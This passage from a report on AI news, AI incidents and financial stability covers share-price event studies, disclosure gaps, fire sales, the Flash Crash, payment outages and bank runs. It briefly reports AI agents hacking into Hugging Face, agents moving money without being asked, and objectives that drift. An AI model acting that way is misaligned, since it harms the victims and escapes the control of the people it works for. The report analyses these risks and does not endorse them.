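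An event study that dated the news to DeepSeek-R1's release and covered the next three trading days would have missed the fall. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (Li, 2025) examined 152 listed companies in China's AI industry and also found a significant reaction to the release.

The largest loss that AI news had caused any single company came from a competitor's good product, and no AI system had failed or hurt anyone.

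### New capabilities: February 2026

Shares in software and cybersecurity companies fell several times in February 2026, as investors feared that new AI tools would do work those companies charge for. In the best-studied case, IBM's shares had their steepest daily fall since 2000 when Anthropic said that its models could help to modernise programs written in COBOL. This programming language from 1959 still runs core systems at many banks and insurers, and consultants and computer companies earn steady income from maintaining those systems.

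*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) measured how the shares of 31 companies reacted. Eight of the companies sold services for old software, sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that use it, and seven were other software companies that served as the benchmark in place of the whole market. Over the three days centred on 24 February, the average abnormal return was −6.39 per cent for the service companies and −2.61 per cent for the users. The users' loss is odd, because cheaper modernisation should save them money. Other bad news for financial companies may have come out on the same days.

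The result depends heavily on one day. If the window starts on 24 February instead of the 23rd, the service companies' loss shrinks to 0.92 per cent and the users show a small gain. About 5.5 percentage points of the service companies' 6.4-point loss came on Monday 23 February, when CNBC covered the story. Gong's standard error of 1.4 points also looks too small if it treats the eight companies as independent. By the formula in the previous section, an average correlation of 0.3 between them would raise it to about 2.5 points. The loss would still be significant, but by a smaller margin. When Gong allowed for how often each company's official filings mention old technology, the service companies' extra loss fell to 2.6 points and narrowly missed significance. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right.

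Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records of 380 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) to measure how fast AI use grew each week. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed that growth. In the five days around a major release by a leading developer, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 per cent on average. After adjustment for company size and other standard influences on returns, the gap was 0.9 per cent and met only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

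More than half of the gain from exposure to AI came in weeks without a major AI release. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 0.60 per cent a week over the whole period, and by 0.34 per cent a week when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases. However, the records of AI use cover only about 2 per cent of the world's total and probably include too many software developers.

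In *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a paper presented at a European Systemic Risk Board workshop, Stefan Kerbl, an economist at Austria's central bank, asked a small panel of experts to name the biggest positive surprises in AI. They chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1, and DeepSeek's R1. The average effect of the three OpenAI models on American bank shares was close to zero, and their combined effect was not significant. The paper did not test R1's effect on American banks because its American data stopped in December 2024.

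Kerbl also used Nvidia's daily share price as a stand-in for AI news. After controlling for the wider market and bitcoin, a 1 per cent rise in Nvidia was associated with a 0.002 per cent fall in American bank shares, with a standard error of 0.004. That effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even at the edge of the 95 per cent confidence interval, a 17 per cent fall in Nvidia would move those shares by less than 0.2 per cent. Small European banks lost value after the four breakthroughs, and the losses were statistically significant on some of the fifteen horizons tested. But all four events were advances, so they are weak evidence of how bank shares would respond if an AI system interrupted payments.

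### A safety incident: July 2026

The July 2026 incident had no detectable effect on share prices. ABC News' *AI stocks gather more strength, even as Brent oil's price nears $92* (2026) reported that shares in chipmakers and other companies profiting from AI were rising on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The story appeared in mid-afternoon in New York, so part of the rise may have come before investors read the admission.

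Share prices were also too unsettled for a small effect to stand out. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *AI stocks resume their drops and drag markets lower worldwide* (2026) described a "roller-coaster ride" for AI shares on 7 July, two days before the agents' attack began. *Markets Weigh Peace Hope Against AI Fear* (Dittman, 2026) described the main worry on 27 July as whether the biggest technology companies would ever make money from AI. Nobody seems to have published an event study of the incident, so a small effect on the shares of security companies or of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest listed partner, can't be ruled out. In theory, the effect on security companies could go either way, because an attack by AI agents could increase demand for their products or make customers doubt that the products work.

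A large loss at an AI developer could go undetected in a partner's share price. In an example with invented figures, a listed company worth $3,000 billion owns a quarter of an AI developer worth $1,000 billion. An incident that cuts the developer's value by 10 per cent costs the partner $25 billion, or 0.8 per cent of its own value. If the partner's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.2 per cent, an abnormal return has to exceed about 2.4 per cent to be statistically significant. The developer would have to lose more than a quarter of its value in one day to move the partner's shares by that much.

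The direct cost of the July incident was tiny on that scale. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time, worth between $4 million and $15 million, to investigate. Some of that may have come out of its existing research budget. Forlini expected a larger effect on the price OpenAI could get for its shares in an eventual IPO. If so, OpenAI's owners may bear a loss that no event study can date, because the company had no daily share price in July.

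### Warnings from the industry: 14 September 2026

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the advance of their models because of safety risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. On Monday morning the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 1.2 per cent to a six-week low. Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026) called the warnings the "starkest threat yet" to the large sums being invested in the industry.

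Monday's closing losses were much milder, and a planner who relied on that day's early headlines would have greatly overstated the reaction. The Dow ended down 0.29 per cent, the S&P 500 0.48 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite 0.56 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The next day all three fell again, by 0.69, 0.52 and 0.84 per cent, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) linked to an expected rise in interest rates.

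Sector movements are more informative than the overall index. Technology shares fell 1.67 per cent on the Monday. If they make up about a third of the S&P 500, the rest of the index rose by about 0.1 per cent. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reported that chipmakers did worst. Communication services did best, gaining 2.79 per cent. That sector includes Alphabet and Meta, which both develop frontier models. Investors who feared a catastrophe or strict rules for developers would probably not have bought those two. The pattern fits better with investors expecting a slower AI race, in which chipmakers would sell fewer chips and their customers would spend less. However, Alphabet and Meta have many other businesses, and unrelated news may have lifted their shares.

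Even the fall in technology shares had several possible causes. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, the yield on 30-year US government bonds had reached 5.38 per cent, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88 per cent. Higher interest rates hurt technology shares in particular because they reduce the present value of profits far in the future.

Investors may also have doubted that the warnings would change anything. Members of Congress had floated a "kill switch" for rogue AI and federal vetting of models, but President Trump had called the fears a "hoax", according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). Under the opening section's equation, a frightening statement costs shareholders little if it barely raises the probability of a costly law. Four days after the sell-off, the Nasdaq was still up 13 per cent for the year.

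### Expected policy: 5 November 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on Tuesday 3 November 2026, and investors at first welcomed the result. On Wednesday the Dow rose 3 per cent and the S&P 500 1.6 per cent, helped by a fall of more than 8 per cent in the oil price, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). But on Thursday the Dow closed down 3.4 per cent, the S&P 500 4.4 per cent and the Nasdaq 5.5 per cent, their worst day since April 2025. The seven largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026).

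The size of the market reaction again depends on the window chosen. Over Wednesday and Thursday together, the S&P 500 lost about 2.9 per cent and the Dow only 0.5 per cent. By 11 November, after a one-day gain of 1.3 per cent, the S&P 500 had recovered almost all of Thursday's loss, according to Choe's *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*.

#### Three explanations

Most reports attributed the losses to expected limits on data centres. Voters had backed restrictions in almost all of 41 ballot measures, and the incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium on approvals. The bank Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. The pattern of losses supports this explanation. On Wednesday, while the overall market rose, the power company Vistra fell 14 per cent and Vertiv,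 which makes equipment for data centres, fell 13 per cent. Shares in some of the large technology companies that pay for the construction rose.

Investors may instead have feared tighter regulation of AI in general, which some of the new Democratic members had called for. The analyst Adam Crisafulli saw the losses as a reaction to growing "headline" risks around AI, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026). Fear of regulation would explain why the losses had spread to Alphabet and Meta by Thursday. It does not easily explain the delay, since investors already knew on Wednesday which party would control Congress.

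A third possibility is that AI shares had become so expensive that almost any bad news would have set off heavy selling. AMD, a chipmaker whose shares had risen 155 per cent in the year to mid-September, fell more than 17 per cent on 5 November. Nvidia, which had risen 18 per cent, fell about 9 per cent. The chip companies Qualcomm and Arm each lost about 11 per cent after weak industry results unrelated to the election. South Korea's main index, which is heavily weighted towards memory-chip makers, had dropped 5.28 per cent before New York opened. That fits a loss of confidence in chips, although fewer American data centres would also hurt Korean suppliers.

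A rough calculation suggests that the Texan moratorium alone cannot justify the fall. If half of Nvidia's future profit depended on new American data centres (an invented figure) and Texas permanently lost all of its planned capacity, Nvidia would lose 0.5 × 27, or 13.5 per cent, of its value. A 9 per cent fall would then imply that investors gave this extreme outcome a probability of two in three. But Hinojosa had proposed a pause until certain protections were in place, and developers could build in other states. Restrictions elsewhere would raise the expected loss, but the analyst Dan Ives had a reasonable case when he told Mollman that investors were pricing in an end to the whole building programme.

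#### How to tell them apart

The three explanations imply different patterns of losses across companies. If data-centre limits were the cause, abnormal returns should depend on how much of a company's planned capacity was in Texas and other states with new restrictions. Owners of data centres already in operation might have gained, because their capacity would become scarcer. If investors feared wider regulation, developers of AI models should have lost value even if they had all the data centres they needed. If high valuations were the cause, losses should be larger for shares that had risen more and were more expensive relative to profits, regardless of the company's location.

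The index recovered even though no state had withdrawn its restrictions by 11 November, which counts against a purely political cause. But an index can recover while some of its companies do not, and other news helped this recovery. *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash* (Barrett, 2026) mentions one example, the strong jobs report on Friday 6 November. If Vistra and Vertiv stayed well below the market after 11 November, investors probably still expected limits on building. Hinojosa's first decisions as governor in January 2027 will provide clearer evidence, because a surprise in either direction should move the same shares again.

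Fear of data-centre limits probably started the selling, and high valuations probably made it so large. The evidence that wider AI regulation was the main cause is weaker. Nobody has yet done the company-by-company study that could confirm this.

### What companies tell investors about incidents

Share prices cannot react to incidents that investors never hear about. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It has no special rule for AI incidents.

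*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how much investors can learn about AI incidents from company filings. It covers 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 official filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted both into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had published filings before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of these cases (1.7 per cent).

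Company filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A conversation in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die counted as covered because Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. The researchers found no matching warning for changes to Google's search engine that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

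Warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose type a company never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But most warnings are general, and stay general after an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warnings to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

A company may have a legitimate reason to leave an AI incident out of its filings. An incident that costs $15 million equals 0.001 per cent of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, and a lawyer could honestly call it immaterial. The possible change in regulation would affect the company's value far more, but it is much harder to estimate. Allmendinger and colleagues observed filings, not costs, so they could not tell whether the missing harms were financially trivial or important enough to disclose.

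In share-price studies, the event date therefore usually depends on when a journalist, a victim or an official makes the incident public. Many incidents with no market reaction will be ones that investors had barely noticed. The disclosure gap is widest for private companies, which do not have to file at all. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any listed company in the study except Alphabet.

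### Have harms or expected policy moved prices more?

On the raw figures, expected policy has moved prices far more than any safety incident. The S&P 500 fell about nine times as far on 5 November as on the Monday after the warnings, and the July incident had no visible effect. The pattern was similar after Fukushima, when power companies' shares fell furthest where governments acted or where the damaged plant's owner faced the costs.

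The July incident killed nobody, stopped no essential service and happened at a company without listed shares, so it cannot show how investors would react if a listed developer's agents shut down a hospital network.

The two causes are also connected. An incident can alarm experts and voters, who then press for laws, so part of its effect on prices may come months later, as a reaction to policy. The September warnings came less than three weeks after the full technical reports on the July incident. But this effect probably explains little of the November fall, because opponents of data centres campaigned mainly on electricity, water and household bills. The price moves on 5 November are therefore a poor measure of what a safety law would cost shareholders.

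*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) suggests that investors price the dangers of AI. It examines companies outside the technology industry after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using environmental, social and governance ratings to measure how well each company managed its risks. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9 per cent and the best-rated fifth about +1.0 per cent. The difference was concentrated among heavy users of AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts, but options that pay out in a crash became more expensive for the badly rated companies. The paper concludes that investors had begun to demand compensation for the risk of rare disasters. It reports a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman and news reports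 linked the decision to safety.

Ceccarelli and Wang's findings call for caution, partly because the head of the US central bank gave a speech on the day of ChatGPT's release that lifted the S&P 500 by about 3 per cent, and such a jump can affect well-run and badly run companies differently. Among heavy users of AI, the worst-rated companies beat the best-rated by about 55 per cent over the two years after the release. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward for bearing risk, but it could also mean that investors were mistaken to mark those companies down at first. Their measure of danger also includes fines and enforcement, so it does not separate harm from policy.

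Studies of actual incidents can be even less reliable. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21 per cent after AI incidents at American financial companies, which is as bad as a typical bankruptcy and many times worse than a typical data breach. But the average comes from only five companies. Four losses of 5 per cent and one of 85 per cent would produce the same figure, so it is a poor guide to how far a company's shares would fall after the next incident.

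The dated comparison in this section has the same weakness, because it includes only one event of each kind. If the kind of news made no difference, expected policy would still have a one in five chance of ranking first. The way the events were selected makes this worse, because people remember 14 September and 5 November as AI events because shares fell, and rarely remember days when equally alarming news left prices unchanged.

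Anthropic's listing will eventually allow a better test, because a developer of frontier models now has its own daily share price. But an estimation window typically needs about 120 trading days, and Anthropic will not have that many until about May 2027. Until then, if its price falls after an incident, researchers will lack the usual benchmark for estimating how much of the fall the incident caused.

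## How an incident could spread through the financial system

An AI safety incident could harm the wider financial system if it caused losses at banks and funds that have borrowed heavily, or if it disabled a firm that others rely on to make payments. A fall in share prices alone makes shareholders poorer but does not stop anyone from paying a bill or taking out a loan. A loss of control at a large developer would probably do most of its damage through falling prices, while an AI-enabled attack on a bank or its suppliers would do most of its damage by disrupting operations.

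### Borrowed money and forced sales

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, can turn a small loss into much larger selling. For example, a bank might have assets of 100, debts of 90 and equity (the owners' money) of 10. If its assets lose 2 per cent of their value, its equity falls to 8, and it has to sell 18 of assets and repay debt with the proceeds to return to its old ratio of debt to equity.

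| | Before | After the loss | After the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Debt | 90 | 90 | 72 |
| Equity | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Debt ÷ equity | 9 | 11.25 | 9 |

Equity falls by a fifth, to 8, so the bank can carry only 72 of debt at the old ratio. It has to sell 18 of assets and use the money to repay lenders, so a loss of 2 has led to sales of 18. In general,

sales = assets × (debt ÷ equity) × percentage loss

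which here is 100 × 9 × 0.02.

If these sales push prices down, they hurt other firms. *Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) models such "fire sales" by assuming that banks sell assets to return to their old leverage, that they sell some of everything they own, and that each asset's price falls in proportion to the amount sold.

Because banks sell a slice of everything, trouble can jump from one market to another. Suppose half of the bank's assets are AI shares and half are government bonds. A 4 per cent fall in the AI shares causes the 2 per cent loss, and the bank sells 9 of each. If this lowers the price of the bonds by 0.9 per cent, a second bank that holds 100 of the same bonds, with debts of 95 and equity of 5, loses 0.9. It then has to sell 100 × 19 × 0.009, or about 17, although it never owned an AI share. (These figures are invented, and government bonds usually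 absorb sales more easily than this.)

In the model, the damage a bank does to others is the product of its size, its leverage, its exposure to the original shock and its "connectedness". Connectedness is high when the bank owns hard-to-sell assets that other banks also hold. A bank with no debt therefore passes no losses to other banks, however large its own loss. A small, heavily indebted bank may be very vulnerable to other banks' sales while posing little danger to them. Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks during the government debt crisis of 2010 and 2011, and found that banks that were vulnerable in the model tended to lose more of their share value.

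Real banks have more options than modelled ones, because they can issue new shares and accounting rules let them recognise losses on loans slowly. When Greenwood and colleagues allowed for gradual selling, the sales took longer but the total losses were the same.

Hedge funds, investment funds that often borrow to enlarge their bets, can be forced to sell quickly when share prices fall. They pledge their shares as security for loans from banks known as prime brokers. When the shares lose value, the broker demands more cash, often within a day. This demand is known as a margin call, and a fund that can't meet it has to sell. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* estimated that hedge funds' borrowing against shares had grown by about 40 per cent in a year. The funds had also concentrated their holdings in fewer sectors, such as chipmakers.

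Some funds open to ordinary savers are designed to sell when markets fall. A leveraged exchange-traded fund that promises twice an index's daily return holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall 5 per cent, it holds $190 of shares against $90 of investors' money, so it must sell $10 of shares to return to a ratio of two to one. American funds of this type hold about $200 billion. If all of that were investors' own money and every fund doubled the daily return, a 5 per cent fall would force about $20 billion of sales that day. Leveraged funds are small compared with the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds, but they have grown fastest in AI shares.

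### How companies pay for AI investment

AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England. A fall in their shares therefore hurts anyone who owns the index. But most people who own it through a pension have not borrowed to buy it, so nobody can force them to sell. The collapse of technology shares between 2000 and 2002 wiped out trillions of dollars without causing a banking crisis. Much smaller losses on American mortgages caused one in 2008, because banks had financed the mortgages with debt.

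AI investment is becoming more like the second case. Until 2025, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres mostly from their own cash, but they now borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's latest estimates for these companies, known as hyperscalers. The Bank expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It estimates that their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. These commitments are promises that do not count as debt in a company's accounts, such as a guarantee for a separate company that borrows to build a data centre.

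Weaker borrowers are involved too. In the first half of 2026, AI companies accounted for 41 per cent of new borrowing in the American market for risky bonds, excluding bonds that replaced old ones. By one reading of an OECD estimate cited by the Bank of England, private credit funds, which lend outside the banks and the public bond market, provided 34 per cent of the finance for AI investment in 2025, up from 9 per cent in 2024.

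An incident could reach the lenders that finance data centres through a chain of contracts. Suppose a government orders a developer to withdraw its main model for three months, and the developer stops paying rent on its data centres. The company that owns the buildings then cannot repay its loans, and whoever guaranteed those loans has to pay. The lenders can seize the buildings, but these may be worth little if they cannot house the latest chips. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, and nobody knows whether the data centres will stay useful for that long.

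Circular financing makes the losses more likely to occur together. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports this as $10 billion of sales. If an incident halves the developer's value and stops its orders, the chipmaker loses $5 billion on its investment and also the next $10 billion of sales. A lender that had treated the two companies as separate risks would find both in trouble at once.

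Debt may also harm the wider economy more than falling share prices. In a Bank of England scenario of a collapse in AI valuations, higher corporate borrowing costs caused about half of the damage to British output, and lower share prices caused 36 per cent.

The share-price falls of November 2026 provided a partial test of the price route. Morningstar reported that companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week and that hedge funds made the moves larger by cutting their borrowing, but that there was little effect on other markets. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also found that hedge funds had contributed to a rise in the interest rate on French government debt, again with limited effects elsewhere. So forced selling already amplifies price moves, but it has not yet set off the chain of sales in the fire-sale model. Investors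 were also reacting to the prospects of AI companies, and did not have to consider whether a dangerous model was still running, as they might after a safety incident.

### Automated selling and the Flash Crash

Computerized trading can amplify a fall in prices even without heavy debts or bad news. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010) reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

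Shares were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts' value follows the index, so selling them protected the company against a further fall. The company set the program to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

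High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. Trading volume rose, and the fund company's program reacted by selling faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, even though the high volume suggested demand, and their price fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

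At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover. But some individual shares still had almost no buyers, because many automated trading firms had switched off their systems when they saw such strange prices. Some shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day at its lowest point, but most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades.

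People still argue about the cause. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that helped push prices down, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But the crash did not require any program to malfunction. The seller's rule was reasonable if other traders behaved normally, and switching off was reasonable for each firm that did it.

Programs based on modern AI could go wrong in a similar way. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026 that AI agents might respond alike to the same prompt or event and so amplify price swings when markets are under stress. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from the ones their owners had set.

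Even a weak correlation between agents' trades can greatly increase the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share at random. Most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is √1,000, or about 32 shares. If the agents' decisions have an average correlation of just 0.1, any two agents would still look almost independent, but the typical imbalance would be √(1,000 × [1 + 999 × 0.1]), or about 318 shares, which is about ten times as large.

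There are good reasons to doubt that herding by AI agents is an immediate threat. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Two agents built on the same model may also behave differently if their owners give them different goals, data and limits. Human traders copy one another too, so replacing them with agents does not necessarily make a market more uniform. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. It told Parliament in April that it planned to test for herding, after a committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

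A loss of control could also make many firms' trading agents stop at the same moment, if a developer had to switch off the model they all used. The market would lose buyers just as alarming news arrived, much as it lost buyers when firms shut down their systems during the 2010 flash crash.

### When payments stop

Large banks pay one another through accounts at the central bank. The main American system, Fedwire, carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, and five banks sent close to half of it. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) estimated what would happen if a cyberattack disabled one of those five.

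"Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System: A Pre-Mortem Analysis" uses the real payments for each day of 2018 to simulate an attack that leaves a bank able to receive money but not send any for a whole day. This is realistic because Fedwire credits a bank's account even if the bank's own computers are down. Every other bank pays as usual, so the attacked bank becomes a "liquidity black hole" that absorbs their money. The paper then calculates each bank's reserves, the money in its account at the central bank, at the end of the day. It counts a bank as impaired if its reserves are more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days.

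On average, the attack impaired 31 per cent of the network. The 2021 working-paper version of the study puts the figure at 38 per cent. In that version, only about 6 per cent of banks were impaired, but they held 38 per cent of all bank assets outside the attacked bank, because the largest banks mostly pay one another. An attacker who somehow knew the worst possible day could do about 63 per cent more damage than on an average day.

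The working paper also tested the failure of a supplier to several large and medium-sized banks. When all the supplier's clients stopped sending payments at once, banks holding an average of 60 per cent of total assets were impaired. When an attack on a single large bank lasted five days, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

Worried banks might also hold back payments to protect their reserves. This hoarding barely raised the number of impaired banks, but the missing payments could exceed two and a half times daily US GDP. Companies would be waiting for money their customers had already tried to send.

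An impaired bank, meaning one with unusually low reserves, can still be solvent and able to make all its payments. American banks held about $2 trillion of reserves in 2018, so a shortfall of $122 billion is roughly 6 per cent of the total. The main calculation also leaves out any response, although other banks could stop sending money to the bank that was absorbing it if they knew about the attack. The fifth-day shortfall is much more alarming, at about half of all reserves. A short interruption can also turn into a real loss if an attack destroys a bank's records and its customers dispute who paid whom. For the worst-affected 5 per cent of impaired banks, the missing money was at least 37 per cent of their core capital.

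An AI-enabled attack on a bank, a cloud company or a supplier of payment software is a greater danger today than an outage of a popular AI model. If such a model went offline for a day, banks that use it to summarise documents would work more slowly, but their payments would continue. When Finastra, a supplier of payment software, disconnected its servers after an apparent ransomware attack in March 2020, some of its customers lost access to payments.

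Fixing software weaknesses can also cause disruption. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in freely available software, according to the Bank of England. Banks and their suppliers have to fix the real ones before attackers exploit them, and a rushed fix can break a system, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Breeden advised authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before.

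### Bank runs by customers' agents

Banks promise to repay deposits at any time but lend most of the money for years. In a bank run, so many customers withdraw that the bank runs out of cash. Bank runs can already happen very quickly without AI. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, mostly through phones and computers.

AI agents could speed up a bank run, or start one without any panic among customers. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reported that some customers of American banks had given agents their passwords, and that a few of the agents appeared to have acted without being asked. An economist cited by Mills suggested that agents could start a run simply by moving their users' cash to accounts with higher interest. Banks rely on most people leaving money in low-interest accounts because moving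 it is a nuisance, but agents could move it for them. A bank with 15 per cent of its deposits in cash would run out if agents moved 20 per cent of its deposits on the same morning, even if every customer trusted the bank.

Several obstacles make it harder for AI agents to drain a bank's deposits. Banks including JPMorgan have begun to block agents, and say they have seen no rogue activity. Many agents may get permission to read an account but not to move money from it. Deposit insurance, which in the United States covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, removes most households' reason to flee a weak bank, and a well-informed agent might tell a worried customer to stay. But insurance doesn't stop an agent from moving money to earn better interest. To keep those deposits, the bank would have to raise its own rates, which would reduce its profits but probably keep it open.

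A cyberattack could either discourage or encourage a bank run. Eisenbach and colleagues pointed out that customers have less reason to hurry if the attacked bank cannot pay anyone, because they gain nothing by being first in the queue. But customers of other banks may not know whether their own bank is next, and those banks can still pay out, so a run could start at a bank that nobody had attacked.

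### Why the Binance theft did not spread

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). The attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, according to a Futurism report on the company's investigation. Ori Segal, a security executive, thought the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

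A month later the Bank of England still described the British financial system as resilient and the spillovers between markets as limited. This was partly because the theft was relatively small. It was about one-twentieth of the $122 billion shortfall that would follow a one-day attack on a large American bank, and a tiny fraction of the value that Nasdaq companies lost in one week of November.

But how a loss is financed probably matters more. FTX, another cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and the damage spread much further. Companies that had lent to FTX and its sister firm failed. Cryptocurrency customers of Silvergate, a Californian bank that served the industry, withdrew about two-thirds of their deposits within three months. The bank sold bonds at a loss to repay them and announced in March 2023 that it would close.

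In the fire-sale model's terms, FTX had more leverage and stronger connections than Binance. The theft from Binance took coins from one company, and no one has shown that it forced heavily indebted investors to sell. Banks also don't need a cryptocurrency exchange to pay one another. The thieves had no reason to sell everything at once, because stolen coins are easier to trace when they move in large amounts. The same $6.3 billion loss would be far more dangerous at a bank with $10 billion of equity and many lenders.

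### What interrupts each route

Circuit breakers, which stop trading after a sharp price move, are meant to limit how far an incident spreads through prices. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have instead rejected trades outside a moving price band and paused a share if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. If the whole S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and at 20 per cent the market closes until the next day. This market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500's closing loss of 4.4 per cent on 5 November 2026 was well short of the 7 per cent threshold.

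A pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, which the market lacked in 2010. But it does not cancel margin calls, and it can make things worse. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares inside them had also stopped trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Breeden raised the possibility of a similar "kill switch" for AI trading agents, which would need careful design because switching off every agent at once would also remove buyers.

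Central banks can lend to a bank that is short of cash, taking its assets as security so that the bank does not have to sell them. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York paying for government bonds that it could not pass on to their buyers. The US Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. Damage to buildings and communications in the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted payments, and the Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion the next day.

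Emergency loans work less well against the fire sales described earlier. The bank in the table has lost 2 of its equity, and another loan would not bring its debt ratio down, but new equity would. If its owners or the government put in 1.8 and the bank used the money to repay debt, it would have equity of 9.8 and debt of 88.2, which would return the ratio to nine without any asset sales. So 1.8 of new equity lowers the ratio as much as selling 18 of assets. Greenwood and colleagues found that modest injections into the right European banks could have cut the system's vulnerability to fire sales by more than half. Hedge funds are a harder problem, because they cannot normally borrow from the central bank.

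Lending cannot repair a bank's computers, and a bank whose systems are down may be unable to request a loan or send the money on, so the operational route also needs fallback systems. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's wartime "Power Banking" programme, and whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild from bare machines. Eisenbach and colleagues argued that governments would probably have to provide shared backups for the most important markets, because each bank would pay the full cost of its own backup while much of the benefit would go to others. A backup also has to differ from the system it replaces, because the two will fail together if they run the same faulty software or depend on the same AI model.

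## What regulators and governments can do in the first days

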